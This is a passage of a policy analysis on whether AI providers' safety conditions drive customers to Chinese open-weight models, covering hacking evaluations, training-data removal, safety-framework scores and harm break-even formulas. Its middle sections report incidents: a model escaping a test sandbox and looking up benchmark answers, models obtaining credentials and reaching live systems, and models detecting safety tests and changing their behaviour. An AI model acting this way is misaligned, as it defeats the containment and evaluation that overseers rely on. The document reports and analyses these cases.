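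K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this, so the assessment shows that they are weak. It also shows that K3 is less capable than the American models. But the testers had switched off the American models' filters to measure the most those models could do, so the assessment doesn't show how much help a criminal could get from them as sold. Judging whether exit is dangerous requires comparing K3 with the American models as sold.

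Suppose, as a rough approximation, that the damage a hacker does is proportional to the number of steps the model completes. K3 completes 17 steps to an unfiltered American model's 28.5, or about 60 percent as many, so the hacker does better with K3 if the American provider's filters and monitoring stop more than about 40 percent of the hacker's work. Damage isn't really proportional to steps, because half an attack may do no damage. But the threshold falls as open models improve. If an open model were 90 percent as capable as the closed ones, the hacker would do better with it once filters stopped more than 10 percent of the work.

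Neither tester is neutral. CAISI has the interests described earlier, and the British institute relies on American developers to share their new models voluntarily, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them and with Washington. K3's overall hacking score also comes from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so it is less certain than the other models' scores.

### What Moonshot took out

At least one open developer, Moonshot, has taken precautions against misuse. Before publishing the weights of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and from the practice tasks it used to improve the model. The company told Baptista (2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*) that it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

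*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the in-house test Moonshot used to measure the effect. The model gets the source code of a program such as the Linux kernel, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It then has three attempts to take control of the program.

| Model | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
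| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

Removing hacking skills from K3.1 Pro doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But it still gained about 48 points over K3, compared with about 57 without the removal, so Moonshot gave up only a sixth of the improvement. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, a hacker who wants the rest can use DeepSeek's model, which is also open-weight. One developer's restraint doesn't achieve much if its competitors don't share it.

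Moonshot chose the test and benefits from looking responsible, especially since the White House accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips. Still, a company that only wanted good publicity would be unlikely to publish a figure as high as 81 percent. Maier notes that comparisons of a model with and without such a removal are rare, and suggests that other developers could be asked for them.

Removing data from training is also more promising as a method than the result suggests. A few examples can undo a refusal because the model still has the ability. If a model never learned something, a criminal has to teach it, which takes suitable data and, for a model of nearly three trillion parameters, a great deal of hardware. Removing data is therefore one of the few safeguards that still work when nobody supervises the customer. But it also denies defenders the same skills, and Moonshot itself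 argues that open models help organisations check old software that nobody else looks at.

### What developers promise and what the law requires

A developer's practices determine whether anyone tests a model for dangerous abilities before the insurer or a criminal gets it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used 65 criteria, drawn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, to score the documents in which 12 companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks.

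Anthropic came first with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33. The nine American-owned companies averaged about 21 percent and the other three about 14. Of those three, Microsoft's Abu Dhabi partner G42 scored 24 percent, the third-highest score overall, although SaferAI, which did the scoring, had helped write G42's framework. South Korea's Naver scored 10 percent. Canada's Cohere came last with 8, partly because its framework sets aside several risks, such as AI systems that copy themselves, on the grounds that research on them is immature.

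Some of the main alternatives weren't on the list. Mistral, MiniMax, Z.ai and the American company Inflection AI had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks but hadn't done so. Alibaba and DeepSeek had made no such promise. Mistral has at least signed the EU's code of practice, which requires it to give regulators a framework even if it doesn't publish one.

A government that switches to Cohere or Mistral for independence probably gets a provider whose plans for catastrophic risks are less developed. That matters less while those companies' models are well behind the frontier, because a company doesn't need an elaborate plan to stop its model from helping build a weapon if the model isn't capable of it. It would matter more if the Canadian and European investments brought those models closer to the frontier.

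The scores measure companies' promises rather than their conduct. Elon Musk's xAI scored 16 percent, twice Cohere's score, partly by making promises it didn't keep. It had committed to sharing its evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. Moonshot, which isn't in the ranking, published its hacking results.

China also regulates generative AI by law. Under its 2023 rules, a company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a government security assessment and register its algorithm before launch. Companies had registered 346 services by April 2025, according to *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built* (Hogue-Spears, 2026). A non-binding government framework from September 2025 names loss of control over AI as a risk and recommends circuit breakers under human authority.

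These rules do little for a customer in Nairobi. They cover services offered to the public in China, not models, and they were designed largely to control political content. If the Kenyan ministry runs Kimi on its own machines, no Chinese official checks what the ministry does with it. Chinese testing doesn't help much in choosing a model either. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT, a state research institute, tested 15 models from three companies in July 2025 and has found serious risks in Chinese models, but it anonymises most of its results.

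That could change quickly. In October 2026 China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools for finding software flaws. Moonshot announced its data removal about a week later. Hogue-Spears also reports that the Chinese commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July to discuss limiting foreigners' access to their most advanced models.

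If Beijing did limit access, new open-weight models would be scarcer or weaker, so the insurer's best alternative to Claude would be worse. American providers would gain leverage without doing anything. In *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, Jamison (2026) wants Washington to respond by selling American AI as widely as possible, since restrictions on ordinary foreign customers would only send them to competitors. That is good advice for keeping customers, and it would also let providers apply safety conditions to more of them, provided the conditions were mild.

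### American failures by the same measures

Both Chinese and non-Chinese models have broken out of tests. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) records that Kimi K3 escaped a test environment in Britain in August 2026 by exploiting a configuration mistake. It used the internet to look up a benchmark's answers, and nobody was directly harmed.

OpenAI had a worse incident a month earlier. Several of its models were running with reduced safeguards in what the company thought was an isolated environment. They obtained credentials, found a previously unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who disabled the safeguards and failed to isolate the test, rather than a machine that "went rogue". By that standard, both incidents were failures of containment. Hugging Face used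 open-weight models to help fend off the attack, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Safeguards on American models also fail in practice. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. Anthropic could close the hackers' accounts, though, which nobody could have done if the hackers had been running an open-weight model themselves.

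Good results on safety tests may be misleading. Researchers measured how often models recognised a safety test and changed their behaviour. DeepSeek's V4 Pro did so 17 percent of the time, Z.ai's GLM 5.1 39 percent, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 60 percent and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus nearly 80 percent, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. The researchers attributed DeepSeek's low score to weaker reasoning, not honesty. If models behave better when they detect a test, tests will overstate the safety of the models best at detecting them, which are often American.

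On balance, closed American models still look safer for most uses where someone might try to cause harm. Their biggest advantage is that the provider can notice misuse and stop it. A new Chinese training method can't make that possible when people run the weights themselves.

### Where misuse goes

A hacker who fails a provider's identity check can still download an open-weight model or buy access to the provider's own model from an unauthorised reseller.

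A hacker who runs a downloaded model escapes the provider's supervision completely. But finding hackers using open models wouldn't show that they chose those models because of access conditions. Open models are cheap, so the hackers might have chosen them even if Anthropic and OpenAI had never checked anyone's identity.

A hacker who buys resold access to an American provider's model still faces that provider's safeguards. If the provider shuts down resellers, some of their customers might switch to open models, where the provider couldn't monitor them at all.

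Basic security measures also limit how much it matters if users switch to other models. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the AI-run campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. A software update that stops an attack does so whichever model the attacker used. Helping a Kenyan hospital install its updates might prevent more harm than any condition on who may use Claude.

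### How many departures are too many

Let h₀ be the average harm per customer without a condition, h₁ the harm from a customer that stays and complies, and h₂ the harm from a customer that leaves because of the condition. As long as leaving is worse than complying, the earlier break-even rule says that the condition reduces harm overall if x, the share of customers that leave, is small enough:

x < (h₀ − h₁) / (h₂ − h₁)

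Suppose h₀ is 1, h₁ is 0.8 and h₂ is 1.5. The limit is then 0.2/0.7, or about 29 percent of customers. If the alternatives became safer and h₂ fell to 1.2, half the customers could leave before the condition did more harm than good. Better safeguards at Moonshot or Z.ai therefore make it less risky for Anthropic to impose conditions, although more capable Chinese models make customers more likely to leave.

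The 29 percent figure is flawed because it is calculated as if every customer caused the same amount of harm. Suppose a provider has 1,000 customers who together cause 1,000 units of harm, and ten of them are criminals who cause half of it. As before, complying cuts each customer's harm by 20 percent, and leaving raises it by 50 percent.

- If only ordinary customers leave, 565 of them can go before the condition does net harm.
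- If only criminals leave, six departures are too many.

Criminals may well be the first customers to switch to another model when a provider imposes a condition such as an identity check. The check takes an insurer a few minutes, but it could help the police find a hacker. A provider could therefore lose less than 1 percent of its customers and conclude that the condition was a great success, even though it had made things worse.

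A good reply is that open models were available to the criminals all along, and they chose the American one, presumably because it was more useful to them even with its refusals. Forcing them onto their second choice should reduce the damage they do rather than raise it by half. If each criminal's harm fell from 50 to 30 after leaving, the condition would be worthwhile even if all ten left.

A criminal's move to another model is bad for safety if the original provider would have caught them, as Anthropic caught the hackers who used Claude for espionage. The effect of the move therefore depends mostly on how well that provider catches criminals who stay, and the move is good if its monitoring is poor.

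The type of condition also matters. A rule that a person must review refused insurance claims affects only customers who decide claims, so those it drives away will be ordinary customers, not hackers, and the limit for ordinary customers is generous. An identity check affects everyone, including the few who cause much of the harm, so its effect could be much better or much worse than the average suggests.
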